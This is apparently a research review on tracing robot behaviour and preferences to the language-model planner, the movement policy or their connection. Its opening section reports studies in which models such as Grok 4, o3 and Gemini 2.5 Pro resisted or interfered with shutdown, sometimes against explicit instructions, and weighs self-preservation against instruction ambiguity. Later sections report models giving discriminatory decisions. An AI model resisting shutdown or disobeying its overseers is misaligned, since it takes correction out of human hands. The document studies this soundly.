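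Thorstad (2026) reviews the rates for three of the models in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a philosophical critique of arguments about shutdown. Under the original prompt, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the message clarified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate dropped to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

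In these figures, the model and prompt interact, as planner A and policy 1 do. Replacing GPT-5 with Grok 4 changes the rate by less than 5 points under the original prompt, but by 72 points with the first instruction to comply.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This surprised them because system prompts normally carry more authority. The highest rate at which a model disobeyed an explicit instruction was 97%, which News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* attributes to Grok 4 with the instruction in the system prompt.

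Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar environment to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, gives results for five conditions, with 1,000 episodes each.

| Condition | Episodes in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
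| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same priority, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% can't be compared directly with Palisade's rates. Google counted anything but immediately requesting the next task as non-compliance, even a brief look around before complying, whereas Palisade counted only successful interference. The stricter measure makes the three results of 100% more impressive.

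Gemini's written reasoning also suggested a conflict between its instructions. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those episodes, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. Their clarified prompt also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes.

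Besides giving shutdown priority, the clarified prompt told the model to keep calling the command that would trigger shutdown. Without that instruction, Gemini had sometimes issued no command, apparently to accept shutdown. Some of the earlier non-compliance was therefore confusion about procedure, and the experiment doesn't show how much the priority instruction alone affected compliance.

Google's researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found that they worked less well than Google's own prompts. So the same model can comply perfectly under one clear instruction but not under another that looks almost as clear to a human reader.

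A reader of Google's post and one of the researchers largely agreed about what happened in the maths environment but disagreed about what to expect outside it. The reader argued that a model may work out that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. On this view, a better prompt overrides the reasoning without removing it, and the same reasoning will appear in situations the prompt doesn't cover. The researcher replied that reasoning about a single assigned task, combined with instruction-following, is enough to explain the results. He argued that a more general tendency towards self-preservation might exist, but that this experiment is no evidence for it.

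Google's results are good evidence that the prompt can switch the behaviour off in three models, but Grok 4 was not one of them. The model also matters, because Schlatter and colleagues show that models respond differently to the same words. Grok 4 may simply have given more weight to the maths task than to the shutdown instruction. That would explain its behaviour, and it fits well with the fall to 2% under the strongest wording. Thorstad adds that the problem is largely limited to one of the thirteen models, on one kind of task.

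In both the dog experiment and the text experiments, an instruction to allow shutdown reduced interference. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the dog's model had to notice a person pressing a button on camera, and a patrol has no natural end, unlike a set of maths problems. Google's last condition would be easy to adapt by telling the dog to walk three circuits of the room and pressing the button only after the third. If the dog then stopped interfering, the unfinished patrol would be the likely cause of the earlier interference, whereas continued interference would strengthen the case for self-preservation. Repeating the trials with another language model and the same prompt would show how much the interference depends on the model.

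The instruction's position also matters for robots because a manufacturer would naturally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt, while the owner's spoken requests arrive as user messages. A rule that works when a tester says it aloud may work less well in the system prompt.

### Audits of discriminatory choices

Before the work on shutdown, researchers were already testing robots' models for unwanted tendencies, mostly discrimination. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt and colleagues (2022) audited an existing robot algorithm built on CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. According to Azeem and colleagues' summary, the algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people, and chose women as "doctors" less often than men. A picture of a person rarely shows whether they are a doctor, so these selections are close to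 an apparent preference. The audit measured the algorithm's selections, which are closer to actions than written opinions are.

Azeem and colleagues tested language models on a range of robot tasks, including deciding how close to stand to someone, what facial expression to show and how to help in a rescue or at home. The models produced discriminatory answers, for example labelling people described as "mute" untrustworthy but not people described as "able-bodied". The researchers measured the models' outputs without running them on a robot. The models also accepted dangerous and unlawful instructions, but that is evidence about instruction-following, not preferences.

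A recent follow-up, *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), isolates the model's contribution more cleanly. The researchers wrote text descriptions of 3,157 real traffic scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added a detail about the pedestrian, such as gender or disability, and asked four language models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3 stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text gave no gender and for 61% when it described them as female. For pedestrians described as paralysed, Qwen-3 stopped in 10% of scenes and Llama-3.1 in 95%. Both models received the same scenes and wording, so the difference comes from the models.

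These percentages don't show how strong the tendency is in any one scene, because Yoldas and colleagues took the more probable of "yes" and "no" as the decision. A scene in which "yes" fell from 51% to 49% therefore counted as a change from stopping to driving on. The same all-or-nothing rule made the robot always take the blue mug when the probabilities were 31% and 29%. The paper's title also suggests that the biases come from human driving, and American studies have found that drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians. Showing that the models inherited their biases from such behaviour would require retraining them on different data.

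The same researchers tested vision-language models on images, again without a moving vehicle, and got much lower stopping rates. The typical rate ranged from 1% to 30% depending on the model, even in scenes where the model had already answered that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car needed to stop. With text, it was about 70% for Qwen-3 and close to 100% for the other three models. The two tests used different models and questions, so images alone may not explain the gap, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model will make the same choice from camera images as from a text description.

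In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026), a vision-language model picks one of several routes on a map for a robot to follow when delivering a document to a human resources employee. Over 100 runs, the model consistently picked the route to the same employee, giving her an unfair share of the work. The researchers suggest that her age, gender and cultural background made her seem more experienced. The pattern persisted when they repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1.

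All three of those models come from OpenAI, so they may share the tendency, and the prompt could also be producing it in each of them. Swapping the employees' descriptions while leaving their desks in place would help narrow down the cause. The robot would go to a different desk if it was responding to the description, and to the same desk if it was responding to something about the location or the route.

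### Different models in charge of one robot

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models on a physical robot, using the same prompt for each. At Andon Labs, each model in turn controlled a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray, and was asked to do office errands related to delivering butter. The robot had no arms and needed no VLA. Each model chose from the same list of high-level actions, such as driving to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending a message, so a learned movement policy couldn't be the source of any difference between them.

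The benchmark mainly measures how often the robot completes its tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 40% of its trials, Llama 4 Maverick completed 7%, and people steering the robot with the same tools completed 95%. Each model attempted six tasks five times each, which is enough to distinguish Gemini's success rate from Llama's but not from Grok 4's 23%.

The models' habits are more relevant to preferences than their scores. The system prompt told the robot to ask questions only if it needed to do so to complete a task, which leaves some room for judgement. Gemini Robotics ER 1.5, an earlier version of Google's current planner model, asked so many questions that it failed three of its five attempts at the full delivery. Grok 4 rarely waited for people, and in one trial it headed for its dock six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived. When the robot had to identify which of several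 packages contained butter, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected a paper bag but kept turning for a better view until it became disoriented and gave up. In a trial that Sharrock and colleagues describe alongside this one, GPT-5 moved closer, took a photo and answered.

The body, tools and instructions stayed the same, so these differences probably come from the models. But they were seen in only a handful of trials. To get evidence of a preference, researchers would have to count questions and measure waiting times over many more deliveries in which both asking and going ahead were acceptable.

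Sharrock and colleagues also found that the robot would try to drive down stairs when the prompt didn't properly describe its body. It began avoiding them once the prompt mentioned that it had wheels. Someone who saw the robot repeatedly head for the stairs might have thought it preferred short cuts, when the model only lacked the information that the robot had wheels.

In an early version of the setup, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling a robot whose battery was running out and whose charging dock had malfunctioned. The model produced pages of melodramatic text, including a mock therapy session and a musical about docking. The researchers couldn't reproduce this with newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge. The robot's task was still to dock throughout, so a model's tone is poor evidence of what the robot will do.

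### What a model writes and what its robot does

Economists distinguish between *stated preferences*, which people report, and *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they express in response to general questions with their decisions in concrete scenarios. Those principles and decisions are both text, but a robot also has to turn the model's written decision into movement.

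*Black Box Deployed* (2025) questions ChatGPT in the role of a self-driving public bus, and concedes that it may be presumptuous to treat the written answers as a guide to what such a vehicle would do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a mismatch even without a vehicle, in an agent moving through a grid world made entirely of text. The researchers know the best move at every point. They estimate what the model takes the current situation to be and which outcomes it favours, and find a gap between these estimates and its next move. According to *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a commercial robot's movement can also differ from what its language model intended.

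No published study appears to have given a model an open choice in writing and then the same choice while it controlled a robot. A method from the shutdown research would make the comparison fairly easy. *ShutdownMod* (2026) takes a recording of an AI agent at work, cuts it off at a chosen point and inserts a shutdown request in one of several wordings. The model then responds with the whole earlier record in its context. An engineer could cut each of the mug robot's logs just before the planner names a mug and have the model continue from there a few hundred times.

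The engineer would then have three rates to compare: how often the model picks the blue mug when asked a bare written question, how often it does so in the replayed logs, and how often the robot takes it. Suppose these are 50%, 90% and 90%. Something in the prompt, the images or the earlier record is then producing the preference, and the engineer can remove these one at a time without running the robot again. If the first two rates are both 50% and the robot still takes the blue mug in 90% of trials, the language model is probably not the source, and the engineer should check the components further down the stack.

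## Replacing the planner with a human, an oracle or another model

A person can fairly easily replace a planner that writes its instructions in ordinary language, by watching the robot's camera images and typing "pick up a mug" or "go to the table" when the planner would have. Researchers use human planners and other oracles to work out how many of a robot's failures come from planning and how many from movement. The same substitutions would work on the mug robot with some changes, though the existing experiments don't measure preferences.

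### A person as the planner

*EDITH* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) describes a two-armed robot that responds to pointing and glances as well as speech. Smart glasses send the robot the user's view, gaze and speech. The planner, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, turns this stream into subtasks. Each subtask consists of a short instruction and a keyframe, the image from the glasses that best shows which object the user means. The policy is π0.5, fine-tuned on 80 or 120 demonstrations of each task.

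The robot completed 48.6% of trials across three tasks. In one, a user asks for three of six closely packed muffins by pointing at each in turn. In another, the robot sorts tumblers into baskets, and in the third, it passes tools to someone assembling a stand.

To measure how much the planner and the policy each contributed to failures, Lee and colleagues replaced the planner with a person who gave the unchanged policy the correct instructions and keyframes. They counted the increase in success rate as the planner's share of the failures and the remaining gap to 100% as the policy's. The main source of failure varied from task to task, but on average the planner accounted for the larger share. Most of its errors were keyframes from slightly the wrong moment, which happened when the user made requests in quick succession. The policy sometimes failed even with the right instruction and keyframe,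 for example when the keyframe showed a view unlike those in its training data.

Two evaluators took part in this comparison, half as many as in the main experiment. If each ran the usual 12 trials per task, each task had 24 trials, and a success rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 20 points in either direction. The average across tasks is therefore more reliable than the result for any single task.

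The subtraction also attributes each failure to only one part, even when both the planner and the policy would have failed. Suppose a robot's planner identifies the right object in 60% of trials, and its policy carries out 80% of correct instructions. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the robot succeeds 48% of the time. Replacing the planner with a perfect human raises this to 80%, so the planner is responsible for 32 percentage points of failure and the policy for 20. Keeping the planner and installing a perfect policy instead raises success to 60%, which makes the policy responsible for 12 points and the planner for 40. The two answers differ by 8 points because both parts would have failed in 8% of trials. A human planner can't rescue those trials, so Lee and colleagues' method counts them against the policy, which makes their finding that the planner was responsible for more failures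 a little stronger.

Other failures come from the connection between the planner and the policy. When the researchers removed the keyframes from the muffin task, success fell by 41.7 points, partly because the planner sometimes described the right muffin in words that weren't in the policy's training data. Replacing the planner with a person who knows the training phrases would avoid this problem. Under this method, the improvement would count as the planner's share, even though a policy that could handle more phrases would also have solved the problem.

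### Planners that outperform a person

The method assumes that no planner could outperform the human. Two papers from 2025 compared human planners with learned and general-purpose ones, and their results conflict on this point. In *Hi Robot*, by Shi, Ichter and colleagues, an expert typed the commands they expected the policy to carry out best. The policy then made few mistakes, so most of the original system's failures came from planning. A planner trained on robot data did better than GPT-4o, which had no such training.

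In *π0.5*, by Black, Brown and colleagues, the model did better when it chose its own subtasks than when a human expert chose them, and worst when GPT-4 did. Subtracting success rates here would attribute a negative number of failures to the planner. The model probably did better because it had learned its subtasks and movements from the same data, so it generated subtasks it could carry out. The human expert knew what the task needed but had to guess which wording would work.

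### Correct subgoals from a simulator

*LADDER* (2026) gets its correct answers from a simulator. It is a benchmark of 145 tabletop tasks for two kinds of robot arm, with 2,024 simulated episodes for each system. Each task has 1 to 10 subgoals, and each subgoal is to move one object to one place. Nearly all the tasks form ladders, in which a longer task keeps the subgoals of a shorter one and adds more. For example, "put the carrot on the ..." becomes "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate". Objects stay the same size throughout, so longer tasks do not involve harder grasps.

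Each arm has one fixed policy, which was not trained on the benchmark's tasks. When the policies got the whole instruction at once, they completed 85.4% of tasks with one subgoal, 26.9% of tasks with two and none with five. The researchers then put several planning systems above the same policies. As a reference, they built an oracle that takes the correct subgoals from the simulator and moves to the next one when the simulator's record shows that an object has arrived.

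| Instructions the policy receives | When the system moves on | Success over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction at once | Never | 11.0% |
| One subgoal at a time, from a planner | After a fixed time | About 18% |
| One subgoal at a time, from a planner | When the gripper opens after holding something | 21.7% |
| One subgoal at a time, from a planner | The same, but a model checks the image and repeats failed subgoals | 25.0% |
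| One subgoal at a time, from VoLo, an existing planning system | After regular image checks, with new plans when a subgoal fails | About 25% |
| Correct subgoals from the simulator | When the simulator registers the object's arrival | 29.6% |

The policies alone fall 18.6 points short of the reference, while the two best planning systems fall 4.2 and 4.5 points short. About half of the improvement from planning comes from breaking the instruction into subgoals, even when the system moves between them on a timer alone. The rest comes from better timing, image checks and repeated attempts. Without the checks, systems often moved on before the robot had finished a subgoal and never returned to it, leaving 33% to 43% of all subgoals unfinished. Much of a planner's contribution to a long task is therefore detecting when a step is complete.

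Even with correct subgoals and perfect checks, the robots failed in about 70% of episodes. Lee and colleagues' method would attribute 4 or 5 percentage points of the failure rate to the planner and about 70 to the policy. The two studies have opposite results because their tasks differ, so a planner's share of the failures depends partly on which tasks the researchers chose. The planner in *EDITH* has to work out which muffin a person is pointing at, while its policy was trained on the task. The planners in *LADDER* usually receive instructions that name every object, and their policies have to grasp up to ten objects in a row without having been trained on the tasks.

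The last 4 or 5 points are also hard to attribute to any one part of the planning system, because the oracle improves the plan, the timing and the checks all at once. The oracle's score isn't an upper limit either. On the tasks for the Franka arm, the researchers replaced π0.5 with Cosmos-3, a policy from NVIDIA. VoLo then succeeded in 25.6% of episodes and the oracle in 22.2%. That difference is within the margin of error, but the oracle's time limit could explain it. The oracle sets an unfinished subgoal aside after a limit chosen for π0.5, and Cosmos-3 works more slowly, so the oracle may give the right instructions at the wrong time.

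The oracle needs a simulator, so the researchers could not run it on physical robots. They found that a planner with image checks raised success on tasks with several subgoals from 1.2% to 31.0% on one real arm and from 5.6% to 58.3% on the other. On physical robots, a human planner could serve as the reference in place of the oracle.

### Testing the planner without the robot

The researchers also tested ten vision-language models on still images, without a robot. Each model turned the instructions for all 145 tasks into subgoals. The best two, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a fully correct list of subgoals for 93.1% of the tasks. Eight of the ten models scored between 89.7% and 93.1%, which is too close to rank them.

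Keeping track of the scene was harder. Each model had to judge which subgoals were finished in 562 images from recorded episodes, and an image counted as correct only if every judgement was right. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest at 70.8%, and the other seven of those eight models scored between 47.9% and 69.6%. Replacing one leading model with another would therefore change a robot's record of what it has done more than its plans.

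Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner in Google's July model family, also mistakes finished subgoals for unfinished ones more often than the reverse. It correctly recognised 97.8% of unfinished subgoals but only 54.0% of finished ones. In a household, a planner like this might miss that one mug had arrived and send the robot back for the other, so the last mug delivered would be poor evidence of the robot's choice.

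### Why the best score is not a clean swap

A system called GPT-Policy has the highest score in the benchmark, 62.0%. It can exceed the 29.6% reference, which applies only to robots that move using the learned policies, because it uses pre-programmed movements, such as moving the hand to a point or closing the gripper.

GPT-Policy differs from the other planning systems in several ways. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while the others run on Gemini 3.7 Flash. It chooses one action at a time, while the systems that direct learned policies start with a list of subgoals. It also gets exact depth measurements from the simulator. We therefore can't tell how much of the 37-point difference is due to the model.

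Two other systems, PSP-Agent and CaP-X, both use Gemini 3.7 Flash, pre-programmed movements and exact depth. PSP-Agent, which chooses a tool for each subgoal and checks the outcome of each movement, succeeded in 40.1% of episodes. CaP-X, which writes a whole Python program before it looks again, succeeded in 25.0%, no higher than the rate of the best systems with a learned policy. Pre-programmed movements and exact depth are therefore not enough to explain the high scores, and the way a system uses its model and tools matters a great deal. Running PSP-Agent with GPT-6 Astra and changing nothing else would show how much the model contributes to the success rate.

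The same caution applies to preferences. If GPT-Policy replaced both the planner and the policy of a household's robot, and the robot stopped favouring the blue mug, the owner still wouldn't know which of the two had caused the preference.

### Diagnosing failures from video and logs

Substitution requires new trials with a modified robot. It takes less work to study recordings of the original robot and decide which part went wrong in each. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated robot moving around a kitchen. The robot's policy succeeded in 80% of single-step tasks, but the whole robot completed only 19 of 100 longer episodes. Longer episodes offer more chances to fail, but the robot would have completed about 41 if every step had independently succeeded 80% of the time.

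The researchers examined the 81 failures using video, the planner's messages, the robot's movements and the simulator's record of every object's position. They first marked possible errors, such as a failed grasp or a wrong target. They ignored any error the robot recovered from, whether within its next three attempts or later in the episode. They chose the earliest remaining error that prevented success as the primary failure. For example, if the robot never picked up an object, the primary failure was grasping, even if the robot later made the movements for putting the object down.

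Codex proposed a diagnosis three times for each episode, and human reviewers checked the proposals against the recordings. In the final labels, planning accounts for 21.0% of failures, navigation and the robot's position for 25.9%, and handling objects for 53.1%. To test the labels, three reviewers independently classified 30 of the failed episodes, and all three agreed on 26. This is good evidence that different people apply the labelling rule in the same way, but it can't show that the episode would have succeeded if the labelled error had been corrected.

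Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on that question. They kept the policy fixed, added example plans, a visual memory, corrections to the robot's position and corrections to its hand, and then reran the same 100 episodes. The number of successful episodes rose from 19 to 47. The table shows what happened to the episodes that had originally failed.

| Original label | Episodes | Succeeded after the changes | Failed at handling objects | Failed at planning or navigation |
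|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 17 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Navigation and position | 21 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Handling objects | 43 | 9 | 34 | 0 |

Six of the 17 planning failures turned into handling failures, so better planning alone would probably not have been enough in those episodes. The labels predicted fairly well which aid would help. Adding corrections to the robot's position rescued 15 episodes, of which 11 had previously failed at navigation or position and four at handling objects. The researchers warn against reading these matches as a one-to-one account of causes, since a change early in an episode can affect everything after it.

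Labelling and substitution can give different results even when both are done correctly. In the invented robot with a 60% planner and an 80% policy, the planner's error comes first in every trial where both parts would have failed, so a reviewer who chooses the earliest error will attribute 40 percentage points of failure to the planner and 12 to the policy. The human-planner test gives 32 and 20. When two studies report different shares for planning, readers should check how each counted before concluding that the robots differ.

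### Counting choices instead of successes

All these methods depend on a right answer, which an open choice doesn't have. To turn the muffin task into a test of preference, the user would say "give me a muffin" without pointing, and researchers would count how often the robot served each one. They could no longer subtract the robot's score from 100%, so the natural comparison would be a robot with no preference, which would serve each of the six muffins about one time in six.

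A human is a poor replacement for the planner in such a robot, because the person has to pick a muffin to supply a keyframe, and may have preferences too. Suppose a household's robot takes the blue mug 90% of the time, and a human planner chooses it 80% of the time. If the policy follows the planner's choice, replacing the planner with the human will appear to remove only 10 percentage points of the preference. A planner that chose between two mugs by coin flip would remove 40.

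A human planner who has watched the robot drop the white mug twice will probably start asking for the blue one, much as the expert in *Hi Robot* chose commands that were likely to work. This is sensible if the aim is to complete the task, but it makes a weakness of the policy look like a preference of the planner. Researchers who need human planners should use several, record what each one asks for and avoid showing them how earlier trials ended.

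The person could try to stay neutral by giving a vague instruction and a blank keyframe. Lee and colleagues trained their policy on vague instructions and on blank keyframes, but never on both together, so its choice in that condition might be a poor guide to what it does in normal use.

In 90 of *LADDER*'s tasks, the robot has at least two subgoals and the instruction doesn't say which comes first. The test of planners accepts the subgoals in any order, so a model that always chose the carrot first would score the same as one that alternated between the carrot and the spoon. Researchers could count which object the robot picks up first, with and without the planner. Three pairs of tasks share a scene and differ only in whether the instruction mentions the cheese or the banana first. With eight episodes per task, these pairs could reveal only a very strong effect of word order.

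The oracle has to issue its subgoals in some order, and if that order is always the same, the robot will seem to have a preference that actually comes from the order of the list. Shuffling the list before each episode would solve this. The simulator's record would still be useful, because it can show which object the robot touched first even when no choice is correct.

Rules for retrying failed steps can also produce a preference. When a plan in the benchmark has several interchangeable objects, one of the systems moves a failed subgoal to the end of its queue so that a difficult object doesn't use up all the time. If a household robot applied a similar rule to two mugs, it would often deliver the easier one first. Neither the language model nor the policy would favour that mug, so replacing either with a similar one might leave the pattern unchanged, and the engineer would have to change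 the rule instead.

Some patterns persist under many planners. On the Franka arm, 90.8% of the objects that π0.5 misplaced landed in the wrong container. That figure pools results from the policy alone and from all the planning systems that used it. For PSP-Agent, which doesn't use the policy, the figure was 13.3%. These are failures rather than preferences, because the instructions name the container. But if a robot chose the same mug under six planners and a different one when the policy was removed, the choice would probably come from the policy.

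Reviewers labelling the recordings would have no error to find, so they would have to look for the earliest point at which the choice seems settled. In one recording this might be the planner writing "the blue mug", and in another the robot stopping closer to the blue mug before any colour has been named. Reviewers could agree on these points and still be wrong about what would change the choice. If the planner names the blue mug but the policy would have taken it anyway, reviewers would attribute the choice to the planner in every recording, even though replacing the planner would not change it. Labels are still a good way to decide which part to replace first, because they require no new trials.

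## Whether the plan reaches the movement

A planner can name the white mug every time without affecting which mug the robot takes. The policy receives the camera images, and often the user's original request, along with the plan, so it may be able to produce a movement without using the plan. Someone reading the planner's messages would then conclude that the robot clearly prefers white mugs, even if it keeps bringing blue ones.

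### Erasing the target

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* measures how much a plan affects a robot's movements. For their experiments, the researchers adapted π0.5 into a planner and an action expert. The planner writes a short series of waypoints, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper setting and a number of time steps. The action expert turns each waypoint into movements, but it also receives the images and the instruction. The released π0.5 has a different design, so the results don't show that it ignores its own plans.

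To test whether the targets mattered, the researchers erased them. They replaced each target with the arm's position at the start of that movement, which turned the plan into a series of instructions to stay put. They used two measures. *Sensitivity*, or S, is calculated with the images, instruction and starting position held fixed:

S = median change in actions when the waypoint is altered ÷ median change in actions when the random noise is redrawn

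An action expert that starts from random noise varies its movements a little anyway, and S compares the plan's effect with that variation. *Utility*, or U, measures whether the plan helps the robot complete its task:

U = success rate with the plan − success rate with the targets erased

Erasing the targets from the plan changed the robot's actions 0.6% as much as redrawing the noise did, and U was zero. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-step tasks, the robot succeeded in 91% of 500 trials whether or not its plan contained real targets.

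The action expert did respond to other inputs. Swapping the main camera image changed the actions by 281% of the noise effect, and swapping the instruction changed them by 158%. Adding four time steps to a waypoint changed them by 19%, so the plan somewhat affected timing but barely affected where the arm went.

The researchers attribute this to training. If each combination of scene and instruction in the demonstrations has only one target, the action expert can learn the right movement from the images and instruction without using the waypoint.

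### Why a large response can mislead

The researchers then gave the target a direct path into every layer of the action expert. Their simplest version had a very large S but rarely completed a task.

| Version | S for erased targets | U | Success with the plan | Response to a changed image, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 0 points | 91.0% | 100% |
| Direct path without limits | 348% | 14 points | 15% | 27% |
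| Direct path with limits | 42.6% | 7.4 points | 96.2% | 82% |

The distance from the arm to its target is roughly the sum of the movements the action expert has to produce. In training, the unlimited version could therefore get the right answer by dividing up that distance, without looking at the images. In the simulator, it relied too heavily on the planner's target and too little on the images to correct itself, and every failed trial ran out of time. This version also generated its plans by a different method, but that can't explain the collapse, because the same method gave 92.2% success without the direct path.

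In the final version, the target influences only the early, rough stage of generating a movement. During training, the researchers also added errors to the target and sometimes hid it, so the action expert still had to use the images.

Ranking the robots by either S or U alone would have put the 15% robot first, so both have to be read alongside the success rate and the response to other inputs. S also depends on how random the policy is, because a policy that hardly varies will have a large S even if the plan changes its movements only slightly.

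Even the final version succeeded in about 89% of trials when its targets were erased, presumably because the images and instruction are usually enough to work out what to do. The researchers trained each version only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

Neither U nor S can show whether a planner's preference affects which object the robot reaches for. If the instruction is "bring a mug", either mug counts as a success, so U could be zero even if the plan determined the colour every time. S could be large just because the arm approached the same blue mug from another side. A better measure is the share of trials in which the robot reaches first for the blue mug when the plan specifies blue, minus that share when the plan specifies white. This difference is 100 percentage points if the plan fully determines the choice and zero if it has no effect.

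Strengthening the connection between planner and policy can also change which preference the household sees. Suppose the planner has always named the white mug, but the policy has always reached for the blue one. Retraining the policy to use the planner's plans could make the robot switch to white mugs, even though the planner hasn't changed.

### Policies that write their own plans

Some VLAs write a short text before they move, describing the scene and the next step. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, compared this text with the movements that followed in a policy called DeepThinkVLA. When the text stated that the robot would grasp or release something, the gripper moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, it moved by no more than 2 millimetres. Many of those cases may be harmless, since the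 text can mention a grasp while the arm is still on its way, but this explains the opposite movements less well.

The researchers also replaced the text in 100 simulated episodes. The policy succeeded in 86% of them with its own text, 89% with a correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. With so few episodes, the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. The gripper commands changed in 19% to 27% of the edited steps, but the changes weren't clearly related to what the new text described. A policy like this reacts to changes in its plan but doesn't follow the plan, which is another reason not to rely on S alone.

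*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer effect in the same policy. Its ten tasks shared one scene, so the policy could not infer the task from the images. When the instruction named the wrong objects, giving the policy the text it would have written for the correct instruction raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points. Changing the text had less effect in other sets of tasks, where less of the goal comes from language.

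The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. The mug task is closer to Trinh and colleagues' tasks, because neither the scene nor the instruction "bring a mug" determines the colour. A plan that specifies white would be the only input that does, so it has a good chance of affecting the choice, although the policy may still favour a colour because of its training.

Other models also respond to their own text. Karnik and colleagues tested a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, whose text mentioned the green light for traffic going straight but not the yellow arrow for its own turn. When they substituted text that mentioned the arrow and called for a stop, the planned path changed and the car slowed down. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that written reasoning strongly influences a model's decision when the model generates its actions from that text. An engineer therefore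 has to test each policy before treating its text as an explanation of what the robot does.

### Right object, failed movement

A robot can also head for the object in its instruction and fail to pick it up. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured these stages separately in 50 simulated tasks. It counted a robot's "intention" as correct if the gripper came close to the right object at any point, and recorded whether the robot then grasped the object and completed the task. A fine-tuned version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, averaged 84.5% for intention, 54.4% for grasping and 30.4% for task success. In more than three quarters of its failures, the gripper had therefore come close to the right object.

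Under this broad definition of intention, a gripper that passes over the white mug on its way to the blue one would count as intending to take the white mug. For two mugs on a counter, the first clear reach is better evidence of which one the robot intends to take.

When the task was to put orange juice on a plate and an orange was nearby, all the policies also moved the wrong object often. These policies had no separate planner, so an ignored plan can't explain the errors.

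Estimates of the share of robot failures caused by choosing the wrong object vary widely. *Body and Soul* (2026) attributes 24% of failures to a wrong target and 53% to physical execution. *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026) reports that about 75% of its policy's failures were well-executed movements towards the wrong goal, such as a smooth grasp of a distracting object. The studies tested different robots on different tasks, so a household can't use either figure to determine whether its robot meant to take the white mug. A smooth grasp of the blue mug isn't evidence that the planner chose it, either.

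### Policies that leave the planned path

*HAMSTER* (2025) shows how much the policy can affect whether a robot follows its plan. The planner, a vision-language model, draws a path on the camera image, and a separate policy uses the marked image to move the arm. The researchers paired the planner with two policies and examined why each one failed.

| Policy | Failures from leaving the path | Failures in execution, such as a bad grasp |
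|---|---|---|
| RVT-2 | 72% | 28% |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 10% | 90% |

The system doesn't force a policy to stay on the path, and the researchers report that a policy may leave it and handle the wrong object. If the planner drew a path to the white mug, a robot with RVT-2 might be more likely than one with 3D Diffuser Actor to end up at the blue mug. The percentages are shares of failures, though, and don't show how often each policy left the path across all trials. On pick-and-place tasks, the two policies had almost the same average score, 0.79 and 0.78, so an engineer looking only at those scores would have had no reason to suspect a difference.

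The researchers suspect that RVT-2 has trouble reading the path because it reconstructs the scene from several virtual viewpoints, which can break the drawn line into pieces. RVT-2 performed better when it received the path as a separate image. A policy that doesn't seem to follow its plan may therefore be getting the plan in a form it can't use.

### The plan names white and the robot brings blue

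If the planner writes "pick up the white mug" and the robot returns with the blue one, the engineer should first check which object the system matched to those words. *FIT-MAC* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to pick up the bowl next to a cookie box. Its vision-language model selected the bowl next to a ramekin, and the robot grasped that one. In another trial, the model selected the correct bowl, but the gripper repeatedly failed to pick it up.

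If the system identified the white mug correctly, the engineer can rewrite the plan and record what the robot reaches for first and which mug it brings. The table shows three invented robots, each tested with two plans in the same scenes.

| Robot | Plan names white: reaches first for blue | Plan names white: brings blue | Plan names blue: reaches first for blue | Plan names blue: brings blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
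| Ignores the plan | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows the plan but often fails to grasp the white mug | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the plan half the time and otherwise takes blue | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The robot with the grasping problem always reaches first for the mug named in the plan, while the second robot follows the plan half the time. Changing the colour in the plan shifts first reaches by 100 percentage points for the first robot and by 50 for the second. But the first robot brings the blue mug after 60% of plans that name white, so if the engineer counted only the mugs brought, the plan would seem to affect it less than the second robot.

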